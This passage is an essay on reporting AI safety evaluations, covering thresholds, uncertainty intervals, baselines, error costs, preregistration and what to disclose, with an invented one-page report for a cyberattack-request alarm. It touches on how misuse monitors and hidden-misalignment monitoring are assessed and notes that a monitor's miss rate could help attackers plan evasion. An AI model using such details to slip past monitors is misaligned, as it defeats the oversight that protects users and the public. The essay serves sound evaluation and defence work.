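Most frontier AI developers publish their safety evaluations in model reports, also called system cards (Reed, 2025). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers often omit basic details from these reports. Some claim that a model scores "above human average" without saying which humans they compared it with. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a biology test that it had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, which makes the score hard to compare with others unless the report fully describes the changes.

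STREAM is a voluntary standard that covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under STREAM, developers should state in their report which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. They should also give a measure of uncertainty, a human baseline or another point of comparison, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

A report is much more informative when it states both the threshold for a decision and the uncertainty in the measured score. Suppose a developer says that a score below 50% rules out a capability, and its model gets 45 of 100 questions right. The 95% interval runs from 35% to 55%, so the test hasn't ruled the capability out. With 450 correct answers out of 1,000, the interval would be 42% to 48%, clearly below the threshold. But an interval around the score can't show whether models below the threshold are actually safe, which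 is a question of predictive validity.

A score can be misleading without a baseline. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks, so an agent that scores 38% on those tasks may be no better than one that does nothing. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for errors that every grader makes.

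| | Error costs | Comparison with default policies | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | No, but developers of a model must explain any threshold | No | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 15(3) | No | No | No |
| NIST's report on statistical models | No | No | Yes, its main subject |
| STREAM | No, but developers must say which results would change their conclusion | No, but they must give a baseline | Yes |

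None of these texts requires the information needed to work out the consequences of acting on a system's output. Developers' 2026 publications don't fully provide it either. Anthropic's figures for its two-stage misuse alarm and Google's for its Gemini probes don't include a base rate, so readers can't weigh the false alarms against the attacks stopped. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concludes that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", which could mean one chance in 100 or one in 100,000, so readers can't compare it with a threshold.

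Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explains how to choose and run automated tests but leaves out of scope how to interpret the results, which is where decision-makers need help. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), comes closer to providing that help by advising evaluators to state a test's purpose and the context of use it should inform.

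### A one-page report

The page below shows what a company could tell its managers about the rare-event alarm described earlier, which catches 90% of events and flags 1% of harmless cases. The company and its tests are invented.

| | |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to withhold a reply when the alarm flags a request as help with a cyberattack. A flag doesn't lead to an account ban. |
| Threshold | The head of safety set it before the test, after consulting security and customer-support staff. One missed attack counts as 500 needless refusals. Those consulted gave figures from 200 to 2,000. |
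| Expected results per million requests | 90 attacks stopped, 10 attacks missed, 9,999 needless refusals |
| Total harm per million, in needless refusals | Using the alarm: 15,000. Never withholding a reply: 50,000. Withholding every reply: 999,900. |
| Break-even point | The alarm is better than never withholding if a missed attack is worse than 111 needless refusals. |
| Uncertainty | In a silent trial, reviewers found 9 attacks among 1,000 flags. The 95% interval is about 40 to 170 attacks stopped per million, and 60 to 240 needless refusals for the break-even point. |
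| Population tested | 100,000 ordinary requests from one week, and 400 attacks written by company staff, of which the alarm caught 360. All were in English. |
| Unknown | How many real attacks the alarm misses, how well it will work once attackers adapt, and whether they can get the same help elsewhere. |

To decide whether using the alarm is better than never withholding a reply, managers need only one statistic, the share of flags that are real attacks. The reviewers estimate it at 0.9%, with an interval from 0.4% to 1.7%. If a missed attack is as bad as 500 needless refusals, the alarm is worth using when the share is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. The whole interval is above that, so it supports using the alarm. If a missed attack is only as bad as 200 needless refusals, the share must be above about 0.5%, which falls inside the interval, so the trial is too small to settle the question.

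The figure of 10 missed attacks is much less reliable because it depends on real attackers writing like the company's staff. If the alarm catches only half of real attacks, it misses 90 in addition to the 90 it stops. The alarm would still be better than nothing, but managers who believed it missed only 10 might not pay for other safeguards.

The page should also include any realistic alternative. At this ratio, adding the second check described earlier would reduce the total harm, measured in needless refusals, from 15,000 to about 10,600, even if the check repeated a tenth of the alarm's mistakes. The AUC and the distribution of scores belong in an appendix for technical staff.

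### When people disagree about costs

Whoever set the threshold for an alarm that blocks requests has already judged how many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one missed attack. Developers may object that nobody knows the right ratio, so a published one would look more precise than it is, but leaving it out of the report hides that judgment from the people it affects.

The expected errors and the break-even point don't depend on the chosen ratio, so people who disagree about the ratio can use the same page. A customer who thinks it should be 50 can see that, at that ratio, the alarm does more harm than good. If the page also names the person who set the threshold, the customer knows whom to persuade. Readers can't decide from the figures whose view should count when customers suffer the refusals and other people suffer the attacks.

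### Choosing the figures afterwards

A developer who can choose what to report after seeing the results can make almost any model look better. In the second group of ADNEX patients, sensitivity was 98% at a 6% threshold and PPV was 85% at a 50% threshold. The developer could truthfully print both numbers in a brochure, even though no single threshold gives both. At the 50% threshold, the model missed almost a quarter of the cancers.

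Van Calster and colleagues call this kind of selection "performance hacking". They recommend publishing protocols in advance and sharing code and data where possible. Preregistration means filing a dated plan with a public registry before seeing the results. For a predictive system, the plan should name the decision, the population, the threshold or range of thresholds, the comparison policies and the result that would count against using the system. Researchers can add analyses later if they label them as later additions.

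Current standards only encourage this. TRIPOD+AI requires researchers to say where readers can find the protocol or to state that they didn't write one. STREAM asks developers what evidence would falsify their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. Article 9 of the AI Act comes closer to a requirement, but a metric defined in a company's private files gives outsiders little assurance unless they can check when it was defined.

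Preregistration is also easy to defeat when the test data already exist, because a developer can run the test privately and then register a plan that suits the results. A silent trial avoids this problem if the developer registers the plan first, since the cases to be scored haven't happened yet. An outside evaluator who keeps the test cases secret can provide similar protection for a language model.

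### Disclosure and misuse

Some details of a safety test could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving these details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests. The public would get the main findings and the study's limitations, trusted experts would get full threat models and detailed methods, and specific vulnerabilities would stay private.

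This objection is a good reason to withhold the wording of successful attacks, but not the number of harmless requests an alarm blocks. Almost everything on the one-page report could be public. The share of attacks missed is the most sensitive entry, because attackers could use it to estimate how many attempts they might need. A company could publish a range for it and give the exact figure to an outside evaluator.

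Withholding details can also make a system look safer than it is. METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples missing from the public risk report. The outside body should therefore state whether the withheld material would make a reader more or less confident in the published conclusion. An evaluator can usually do this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.
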